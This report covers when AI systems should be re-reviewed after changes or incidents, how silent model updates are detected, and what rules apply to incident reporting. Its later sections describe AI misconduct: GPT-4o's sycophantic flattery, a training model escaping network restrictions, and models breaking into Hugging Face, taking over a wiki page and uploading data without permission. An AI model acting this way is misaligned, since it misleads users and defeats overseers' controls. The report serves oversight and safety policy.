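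This makes a change in a model's surroundings grounds for a new review, even if the model stays the same. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. Once employees use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, which OpenAI regards as a large change in risk. Before allowing this use, the company tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves.

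Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models and looks again at the warnings from staff use. To explain this last step, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a limited group of staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that earlier tests had missed. A single review before staff use would therefore have approved the model on incomplete evidence. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests.

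The rule does not require a new review for changes within a stage. A public chatbot that gains access to users' bank accounts, for example, remains in external deployment, so any new review would have to come from OpenAI's other rules. Similarly, a model can change a great deal during training without leaving the research stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through trial and reward.

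| Test | Changes to the model | Changes around the model | Who judges the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU substantial modification | Covered if unplanned and they affect compliance or purpose | Covered on the same terms | Usually the provider |
| One-third guide | Covered only above one-third of the original training compute | Not covered | The company making the change |
| FDA change control plan | Allowed without a new application if in the plan | The same | The manufacturer, under a plan the FDA has authorized |
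| OpenAI's report updates | Covered if they undermine the case for accepting the risk | Covered, including new integrations | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | No review unless the model changes stage | A move to staff use or release always counts | OpenAI |

### Why internal use is hard to review

OpenAI's stage reviews address a problem that Kwon and Casper found in laws for frontier AI. Rules that apply when a company "deploys" a model assume a clear moment of deployment, but there may be no such moment when a company uses a model internally. A few researchers might try the model, then other teams start using it, and after some months part of the business depends on it.

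The model also changes as this happens. The company can fine-tune it on private code, connect it to other models or copy it into several variants that develop separately. Some companies also use "helpful-only" models internally, which they train to comply with any request, so an internal variant may lack safeguards that the public version has.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a large developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively". Both also require the developer's framework to explain how the company decides when it has modified a model enough to require disclosure, so each company sets its own threshold.

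The EU AI Act probably covers most internal use, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use, but the Code of Practice requires the detailed model report only when a developer places a model on the market. A proposed US federal law has a larger gap, because its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

Kwon and Casper discuss two alternative triggers for a new review. The first is a change in how the system is used, such as when it starts to do work that the company relies on, gains access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. This targets the risk well but depends on the company to report honestly. The second is a mechanical limit, such as a total amount of computation that a model may use in operation before the company must review it. A regulator could check this more easily,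 but the limit would count harmless translations the same way as attempts to break into computers. A company could use both, so that the mechanical limit still triggers a review if a system is adopted so gradually that nobody recognizes it as deployment.

### Abraham and Bucknall's three-part proposal

Abraham and Bucknall would replace terms such as "material change" with tests of behaviour and a list of components, and attach a different duty to each.

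| What happens | How the developer would recognize it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| A capability shift | A large change on a set of benchmarks or in what the model refuses, or a dangerous capability that was absent before | Fully re-evaluate the model |
| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set distance from earlier ones | Update the documentation |
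| A component change | Someone alters the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

Only the capability trigger leads to a full re-review. The other two keep the record up to date, which takes less work and can happen much more often. If the hospital's vendor shortened the tool's system prompt, the vendor would log the change. If summaries then became noticeably shorter, it would update the documentation, and if the tool began to recommend drug doses, the vendor would have to evaluate the system again.

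The proposal covers the system layer more explicitly than most current rules. Its numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and Abraham and Bucknall leave open how to calibrate them and which behaviours matter. Those choices would determine most of the work the proposal creates. With a tight threshold, a developer could spend its time documenting harmless changes in style, while a loose one would catch little that users had not already noticed.

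Requiring only disclosure also seems too lenient for some component changes. Giving an agent the power to make payments can matter more than months of training, but the component trigger does not require the developer to run the capability tests that might reveal the new risk. A better arrangement would use the log to decide when to test. Rewording a prompt would need only a log entry, while a new tool that can spend money or run code would also require the capability tests before release.

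### Small changes that add up

Suppose the summarizing tool makes errors in 2% of summaries when the committee approves it, and the hospital requires a re-review after any rise of more than one percentage point. The vendor then issues ten updates, each raising the error rate by 0.4 points. If the hospital compares each version with the one before, no update triggers a re-review, and the error rate reaches 6%. If it compares each version with the one the committee approved, the third update triggers a re-review because the total rise is 1.2 points.

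Comparing with the last reviewed version also makes the change easier to measure. If the hospital checks a fresh sample of 1,000 summaries for each version, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.4 points between two versions, but would almost never produce a difference of four points.

The hospital should reset the baseline only after a full re-review. If it also did so after a quick check of each update, it would again be comparing each version only with the one before it, and the drift could continue. Research boards face a similar problem with protocol creep, although there the investigator may never propose the changes to the board.

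The tool's overall error rate might stay at 2% while it improves on adults' records and gets worse on children's. Separate error rates for each group would reveal this if the samples are large enough. The hospital could also require a re-review after, say, twenty logged changes, even if every test result looked normal, because a limit on the number of changes doesn't depend on choosing the right measurement.

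A harder case is a model that splits into variants, which Kwon and Casper expect to happen inside companies. If a developer reviews one model and then adapts it separately for coding, customer research and experiment design, each variant should be compared with the reviewed original rather than with its immediate predecessor.

### New capability from an unchanged model

A model can become more capable without any change to its weights. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks before release, and its developer would require stronger safeguards at 50%. A year later, someone gives the model better software for planning its work and lets it make more attempts, and it completes 60%. If only changes to the weights triggered a new review, this increase would not trigger one.

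Developers can anticipate part of this by testing with good tools, generous computing budgets and a margin for future improvement. OpenAI treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what people may get from the model in practice. Its finding about Astra also concerned what the model could do "with the right tools and access". A developer that assumes good tools from the start has less to reconsider when they arrive.

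The developer can also count new tools as changes, as the Code of Practice does. But outsiders invent many of the prompting methods and much of the software that improve a model's performance, so a model can perform better even if the developer has changed nothing. The old rule of testing every three months was partly meant to give the developer a reason to try these new methods on an old model.

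OpenAI's six-month check could do the same job, but only if somebody repeats the tests with the best current methods. A developer that looked just at its own update log would conclude that the model's capabilities had not changed and would skip the update. A sensible rule would therefore require new tests when a published method raises the performance of similar models by a set amount. (Users can also put an unchanged system to a new purpose, which calls for a different trigger.)

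### When the developer judges its own change

The developer knows the system best, and an outsider would need extensive access to judge a change equally well. But most of these tests, like the EU's Code, let the developer decide that its own changes are too small to require a new review.

Clear rules leave less room for gaming, because "any new tool that can run code" is harder to argue about than "a material change". Developers can still adapt to fixed tests, for instance by training a model to do well on a known set of prompts while its behaviour changes on others. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders tests that are not public. They also want legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest, since many developers' terms restrict it. They acknowledge that these measures would not eliminate gaming.

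Someone other than the team that made the change can also decide whether it needs a new review. At OpenAI, the board of the foundation that oversees the company has a Safety and Security Committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models, according to the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026). This shows that the committee has used its power, but nobody can tell whether two is a high or low number without knowing how many releases it considered and how many of those deserved a delay.

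OpenAI has also given four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) access to assess its models and safeguards, as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They work within agreed scopes and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. This improves on self-assessment, although an assessor whose scope is monitoring may not learn that the company classed a new tool as immaterial.

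A less demanding check is to make the developer log every change it decides not to review, with a reason, and have an auditor examine a random sample. Suppose the developer logs 200 such decisions in a year and the auditor examines 20. If 20 of the 200 were wrong, the auditor has about an 89% chance of examining at least one of them. If only two were wrong, the chance falls to 19%. Because a random sample can easily miss a rare but serious mistake, the auditor should examine every decision about the riskiest kinds of change, such as new tools and weaker filters. These checks can't catch changes that the developer leaves out of the log.

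## Detecting changes that no one announced

A developer may leave a change out of its log because it doesn't want to report the change or doesn't know about it. In 2025, infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At the worst point, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). A disclosure rule would not have helped during those weeks, because nobody knew there was anything to disclose. A hospital that wants to re-review its tool after important changes therefore needs its own way to detect them.

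### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's three-part trigger proposal also depends on someone noticing changes. In August 2026 they published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which covers nine companies that offer their own models and seven hosting services that mostly run other companies' models. It has 29 questions, with four extra for the hosting services. One person scored them all using public documents and ordinary access to each API, the interface through which other software uses a model. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores.

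| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Gives models versioned or dated names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes safety measurements | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed version that customers can choose | 5 of 9 |
| Lists which version each general name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

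The providers publish a lot about safety, but customers can't match it to the version they are using. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't identify which of the dated snapshots offered in the API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced them. Anthropic is the only provider that names the snapshot, but some results in its reports are the highest scores across several internal versions.

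DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months. In April 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that the name would stop working in July and would point to a model called V4-Flash until then. It later repeated the final stage of V4-Flash's training and upgraded the API, but did not change the models in its app or on its website, so anyone who tested the app would not have detected the change. By November, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) used the name "deepseek-flash", which contains no version number.

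DeepSeek listed these releases publicly, so they were not silent updates in the strict sense. But a hospital that relied on the model's name would have thought it was still using the model it had approved, unless its vendor had read the change log.

Hosting services can also make changes harder to detect, because they may not disclose the format in which they run a model. Together AI runs one openly available model in a compressed format, and was the only one of the seven hosts to publish the format it uses. Groq runs the same model without disclosing the format.

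The scorecard measures disclosure, not how often behaviour changed. Whatever its score, a provider may have kept its models stable or changed them every week. The scores also rest on one rater's judgement and describe a single period. Finding out whether models change requires testing them.

### Comparing answers over time

The basic method needs no cooperation from the provider:

1. Choose a set of prompts and fix the settings.
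2. On the day of approval, send each prompt several times and record the answers. Once is not enough, because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways.
3. Send the same prompts again later.
4. Test whether the new answers differ from the old ones by more than the old ones differ among themselves.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) worked out the last step for ordinary text in *Model Equality Testing*. Their test counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word) in the same position. It then compares the matches within each batch with the matches between the batches. To judge whether a gap between the two is due to chance, a tester can repeatedly mix all the answers, split them at random into two new batches and measure the gap again. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the random ones, the model has probably changed.

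In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models with the originals and found that 11 differed. At the 5% significance level they used, chance alone would produce one or two such results.

Newer methods look for signals that need less text. Some APIs return log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each of several possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and track the average of these numbers. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned the numbers. (An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a particular model.)

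The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's text output. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. With randomness set to its minimum, a model normally starts its answer to a given prompt the same way every time, but on a border input it switches between the two tokens. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break this near-tie.

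The tester picks five prompts for which the model was equally likely to choose either of two tokens, and sends each prompt three times. An unchanged model has a one-in-four chance of giving the same token all three times on any one prompt, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so on all five. Getting the same token every time on several prompts is therefore good evidence that the model has changed.

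Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test whether a reseller has replaced the advertised model with a different one. They ask the model five questions, 50 times each, and each question asks it to pick from a short list, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices can identify the model.

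| Method | Answers per test | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | About 250 | Under $1 per test | Detected a typical alteration 77% of the time, at a 5% false-alarm rate |
| Log probabilities | 10 | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Ranked a changed model above an unchanged one 92% of the time |
| Border inputs | 15 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Ranked a changed model above an unchanged one 90% of the time |
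| Choice questions | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 per test | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models |

The accuracy figures are not comparable, because the choice questions were tested only on detecting a completely different model, while the log probabilities and border inputs were tested on some very small alterations. But all four methods cost too little to justify leaving a hospital's tool untested.

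Results from live services suggest that unannounced changes do occur. Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the team asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

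The 37 cases are only suspected changes because nobody outside the companies knows what happened. The team deliberately set a strict threshold, so it probably missed some smaller changes. In a separate test with border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. The host's change log confirmed one of them, in which requests for one Mistral model had started going to an entirely different one.

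### How many prompts it takes to detect worse behaviour

Fingerprints can show that a model has changed. But a hospital mostly wants to know whether the tool has become worse at a particular task, which takes many more prompts to detect.

Suppose the summarizing tool is supposed to refuse when doctors ask it to recommend a drug dose, and on the day of approval it correctly refuses 95% of the time. The hospital wants to detect a fall to 92%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of prompts for each version is about:

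n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.95 and 0.92, n is about 1,060.

| Correct refusals after the change | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|
| 85% | 140 |
| 90% | 430 |
| 92% | 1,060 |
| 94% | 8,160 |

Large drops in performance are easy to detect, but detecting a one-point drop takes thousands of prompts. The formula assumes that each version is tested on a separate sample of prompts. If both versions answer the same prompts, the hospital can compare their answers prompt by prompt and often needs fewer prompts.

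Faults that affect only some requests are harder to detect. If a bug affected 16% of requests, as Anthropic's did at its peak, the rate of correct refusals on those requests would have to drop from 95% to about 76% before the overall rate fell to 92%.

A hospital that runs this test every week will also get false alarms. If the tool never changes, 52 tests at the 5% level produce 2.6 false alarms a year on average. After two or three pointless investigations, staff may start to ignore the alarms.

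The simplest solution is to require stronger evidence from each test. At a 0.1% significance level, the hospital would get a false alarm about once every 19 years, but each test would need about 2,300 prompts.

### Tests that allow for repeated checking

Sequential tests solve the problem more efficiently because they accumulate evidence from week to week. In one kind, the hospital starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the refusal rate has fallen from 95% to 92%. Each wrong answer multiplies its money by 0.08/0.05, or 1.6, and each correct refusal multiplies it by 0.92/0.95, or about 0.97.

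If the true rate is still 95%, the gains and losses balance out on average, so the bet is fair. The chance that a fair bet ever turns $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, however long it runs. The hospital can therefore check after every answer, sound the alarm at $20 and have at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false one. If the rate is 92% from the start, the money reaches $20 after about 400 answers on average. (This assumes that a large initial test has established the original 95% accurately.)

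The simple bet is slow to detect a change that comes late. After 1,000 answers from an unchanged tool, the $1 has typically shrunk to about a tenth of a cent, and the hospital has to win back the loss before the alarm can sound. A method from 1954 avoids this by restoring the money to $1 whenever it falls below that.

False alarms will then happen eventually. A higher alarm threshold makes them rarer but slows detection, a tradeoff that *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes. With 1,060 answers a week, a threshold of about $550,000 would keep false alarms at least ten years apart on average. At that threshold, detecting a fall to 92% would take about 1,650 answers, or a week and a half.

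Ordinary statistical tests can raise many false alarms when they are repeated as data arrives. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a test at the 5% significance level after every new observation on data in which nothing had changed. The test gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. A betting-based sequential test gave a false alarm in only 3% of runs on the first dataset.

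Few hospitals will pay people to grade 1,060 answers a week, so they will probably use another AI model as the judge. That model can also change without notice, which is Li's main subject. If the score drops, either the tool has got worse or the judge has become stricter.

Li proposes keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already graded and having the judge regrade them at regular intervals. Changes to the tool can't affect these old answers, so if their scores change, the judge must have changed. With 200 such answers, the method detected a real change of judge model in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. Detection typically took about 500 items, so a hospital could meanwhile spend some time investigating the wrong system.

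### Whether a detected change matters

The most sensitive detectors pick up changes that no patient or doctor would notice. A single step of fine-tuning or new server hardware can set off an alarm. Miao and colleagues also tested models in which they altered only the settings, for instance by asking for answers in lower case. For one DeepSeek model, changes of this size set off the alarm in at least 99% of tests.

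Detectors can also miss important changes. A method that checks only the first token of an answer may not detect that summaries no longer list allergies at the end. A hospital shouldn't treat a fingerprint test that finds no change as proof that its tool still works.

It therefore makes sense to use the small tests to decide when to run the large ones, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest. The hospital could check a fingerprint every hour and repeat its 1,060 refusal prompts only after an alarm, plus once a quarter in case the fingerprint missed a change. Three alarms a year would mean seven full tests, and those tests would produce a false alarm about once every three years.

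When the full test finds a difference, the average can hide which prompts changed and how. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting the share of prompts on which two versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. Suppose 40 of 1,000 prompts change, 35 for the better and 5 for the worse. The refusal rate has improved, but the hospital now has five cases to review, one of which might involve a dangerous dose. The measure does not detect changes in an answer's content when the kind of outcome stays the same, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well.

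This is all monitoring, so people still have to decide how to respond to an alarm and what to tell users. Ferrario and Hatherley warn that announcing every change would overwhelm users with information they don't need.

### Providers who recognize the test

A dishonest provider could send test prompts to the approved model and everything else to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore lists resistance to this tactic as a basic requirement for an audit, along with accuracy and using few queries. The cheapest tests are among the easiest for a provider to spot, because few real customers ask for a random colour 50 times or send the letter "x" every hour.

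A provider can also tune its model to a well-known set of prompts, even without meaning to cheat. The best defence against both problems is a private collection of prompts that look like ordinary work, sent through an ordinary account. For the hospital, these could be invented patient records in the usual format. The hospital should record the model's answers to the whole collection on the day of approval but use only part of it at a time. If the provider learns some of the prompts, the hospital can switch to others for which it already has the approved version's answers.

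Contracts can also hinder detection. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in some form. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit it. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict the use of their services for competing products, which could plausibly cover benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access under a clause of this kind, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

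A hospital does not build competing models, so the broader clauses are probably less of a risk to it than to a rival company or an independent evaluator. Before approving the tool, the hospital would still be wise to secure a contractual right to test it and to share the results with its regulator.

### Identifying each version by a hash

Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if providers identified exactly what they were serving. They could do this with a hash, a short string calculated from the contents of a file. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash. If the hospital records the hash of the approved version, it can later check for changes by comparing that hash with the current one.

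Replicate, one of the seven hosts, already identifies each version this way and lets customers keep using old ones, so it is hard to argue that the idea is impractical. The *Model Documentation Form* for the EU's Code of Practice requires less of online services. When a developer distributes the model's files, the form gives a secure hash as an example of proof of authenticity, but for a service it suggests the web address, which doesn't identify the model running there.

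A hash covers only the files that go into it. If the vendor hashes the model but not the system prompt, someone can delete the prompt's instruction to list every allergy and the hash will stay the same. The vendor should hash the full configuration, including the prompt, filters, tools and routing rules. The hash will then change after even trivial edits, so the hospital will still need its behavioural tests to find out which edits matter.

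The hospital also has to trust that the hash it receives belongs to the system that produced the answer. Cryptographic proofs could establish this, but Chauvin and colleagues reported in 2025 that one such method took several minutes per proof even for a fairly small model. Until proofs become much faster, an auditor with access to the vendor's servers could check the hashes periodically. The hospital's own fingerprint tests would provide some protection between those checks. If the fingerprint changed but the hash did not, the hospital would have good reason to call the auditor back.

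## Re-review after an incident

A hospital's tests of its AI tool, however frequent, find only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to test for. Doctors, patients and other users encounter the rest. An incident trigger makes the discovery of such a fault grounds for re-review, but it works only if someone with the power to restrict or withdraw the system learns of the fault.

### From an event to a decision

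Suppose a hospital's summarizing tool leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and a doctor prescribes penicillin. Someone has to notice the omission and realize that the tool caused it. A safety officer then judges how serious the event was and whether it meets a legal definition of an incident. If it does, the hospital or the vendor has to report it by a deadline. Finally, the committee that approved the tool decides whether to keep it running, restrict it, return to an earlier version or withdraw it.

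Events can get lost at every step. If staff notice half of all serious omissions, connect 40% of those with the tool and report half of the ones they connect, the committee would hear about one in ten. In a month with ten serious omissions, there would be a 35% chance that it hears about none.

The right decision depends on the cause. Restoring last month's version helps if the latest update introduced the fault. If the tool has dropped allergies since it was approved, the old version has the same fault, and if the hospital's redesigned allergy form caused the fault, every version will have it. Technicians who restore an old version and close the case may therefore leave the fault in place.

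### What a report obliges anyone to do

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The provider investigates, assesses the risk and takes corrective action; the authority takes appropriate measures within 7 days |
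| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Filing only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Filing only |
| FDA medical-device reporting | A death or serious injury to which the device may have contributed; a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed; 10 working days for hospitals | The manufacturer investigates the cause; the FDA does not have to reconsider its clearance |

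The EU rule comes closest to requiring a re-review. The provider must assess the risk, which covers much of what a re-review would, and the authority can have a dangerous system withdrawn, but nobody has to issue a new decision that the system may stay in use. The rule will matter mainly once the high-risk requirements apply. For general-purpose models, the EU's Code of Practice can require a new risk assessment after a serious incident.

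The two state laws that require yearly framework reviews are mostly about keeping officials informed. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to take a model off the market. The law also requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that promised there to re-review a model after each incident would have to do so.

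California's definition is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, that can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The FDA's rule covers near misses better. If a pharmacist catches the missing allergy in time, the manufacturer of a regulated device would still have to report the malfunction if a repeat would likely cause serious injury. But hospitals only have to report deaths and serious injuries.

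These deadlines generally start when the company learns of the event, so they don't limit how long it can take to notice one. New York's 72-hour deadline gets a report to officials at most 12 days sooner than California's 15-day deadline, while a fault can go unnoticed for months. A short deadline also leaves less time to find the cause, so the AI Act lets a provider send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

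### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company withdrew the update within days because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release process had no test for it. The company weighed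 the testers' unease against the good results and released the update.

Users then reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Some users had the faulty version for about five days.

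OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Reviewers who assessed each change separately would probably have approved them all.

People often like being agreed with, so the thumbs-up data encouraged flattery in training, and the developer then treated users' approval in the A/B test as a reason to release the model. Incident reports have a similar weakness, because a user whom the chatbot has convinced that a reckless plan is brilliant has no reason to complain. The people who complained had recognized the flattery and may not have been the ones most at risk from it.

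OpenAI restored the old version as incident response. The re-review that followed changed how the company approves updates. OpenAI committed to blocking a release over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

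Even if all four reporting rules had applied to ChatGPT in 2025, none would clearly have required a report of this episode. Flattery alone does not meet their definitions, and OpenAI's accounts do not link the update to any particular death or injury. Public complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring led the company to withdraw the update well before a 15-day deadline would have passed.

### OpenAI's pause in autumn 2026

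OpenAI's pause in September 2026 involved a model under development that the company had not released to the public. It is still a useful example for deployed systems because OpenAI reconsidered several approvals after one safeguard failed, without waiting for serious harm.

On 20 September, a research model in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This disproved an assumption in OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that the run was safe, that the model could not reach the live internet. The safety case had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

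OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The wider pause made sense because a gap in shared restrictions could also have weakened the case for other runs. Similarly, if the hospital found that allergy records were not reaching the tool in its emergency department, it should check every other ward that uses the same connection.

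OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved, although the training process had correctly penalized the model's behavior. Before resuming training of its other models, the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met that standard.

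Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, with no internet access during frontier training. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. (That report dates the incident to 2 September, apparently by mistake.) The re-review may therefore have fixed the known gap without finding other weaknesses. Reviewers can easily stop looking once they have repaired the fault that an incident exposed.

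This was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The first followed a July incident in which its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the strict rule OpenAI then adopted. Automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run or evaluation if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

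Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause. This suits a training run because the company mostly loses time and money if the pause was unnecessary. An emergency department that relies on an AI tool would need a safe way to work without it before adopting the same rule.

Anthropic also paused some of its work after incidents in its own tests and has resumed most of it under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

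### When problems surface

Recalls of medical devices give some idea of how soon problems appear after approval. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

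If this pattern holds for other AI systems, a first scheduled review after twelve months would come too late for many of the problems. But the 43% probably overstates how strongly problems cluster in the first year, because the FDA had authorized many of these devices too recently for them to have had a recall in their third or fourth year. A recall also does not always remove a device from use, because the FDA counts corrections such as software fixes as recalls. The recall date is when the company acted, which may be long after a patient first encountered the fault.

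OpenAI has also disclosed some incidents only after long delays. In September 2026 it published reports on six cases of concerning behaviour by its models. In one case, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services in October 2025 and January 2026 without asking the user. The public therefore learned of the first upload about eleven months after it happened.

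### Who reports them

*An Audit of Protocol Deviations Submitted to an Institutional Ethics Committee* (Jalgaonkar, Bhide and colleagues, 2016) shows how much the number of reports can depend on who is monitoring the studies. It examined departures from approved protocols, such as a missed safety test or an unsigned consent form, that were reported to a Mumbai hospital's ethics committees between January 2011 and August 2014. The committees oversaw 1,387 studies and received reports of 447 deviations from 73 of them.

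| Type of study | Studies | Studies that reported any deviation | Deviations reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored by drug companies | 126 | 63 (50%) | 402 |
| Started by the hospital's investigators | 406 | 3 (0.7%) | 37 |
| Student dissertations | 818 | 5 (0.6%) | 5 |
| Sponsored by government agencies | 37 | 2 (5%) | 3 |

If the investigators' own studies had reported deviations as often as the companies' trials, about 200 of them, rather than three, would have done so. Part of the gap may be real, since drug trials tend to have more visits and tests that can go wrong. Jalgaonkar and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether the other studies had no deviations or did not report them.

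Several details suggest that under-reporting explains much of the gap. Drug companies send monitors to check their trials, and the companies' reports arrived in bunches, as if investigators had filed them after a monitor's visit. The investigators' own studies and the dissertations had no such monitoring. The committee itself found four of the five deviations in dissertations when it read the students' completion reports. It had also found unreported deviations during an earlier visit to a study site.

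A research group with no reported deviations could be running its studies well, or it could have nobody checking them. Similarly, a hospital that hears no complaints about its summarizing tool could have a tool that works well, or nobody checking the summaries. If doctors in one ward report five omissions a month and doctors in a similar ward report none, the second ward may need a visit more urgently.

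Reports in Mumbai also came late and seldom led to a specific decision. Only about one in ten gave the date of the deviation, and the median delay for those was 94 days. The committee acknowledged every report but added its own recommendations in only 18 cases. Of the 323 deviations that the audit classed as major, investigators responded to 70 by promising to take more care and to 43 with no corrective action. Deviations recurred after a stated correction in nearly all the studies.

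Disclosing an incident can bring AI companies bad publicity as well as extra work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, OpenAI, while dealing with the Hugging Face attack, went weeks without disclosing that a model had taken over a wiki page.

OpenAI has since set up a voluntary process that should make it harder to keep cases quiet. Any employee can flag a suspected case and, if overruled, take it to senior leaders. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases take longer, and legal or security concerns can delay publication. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases, but publishing a report is separate from deciding again whether a model may stay in use.

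### Too few reports and too many

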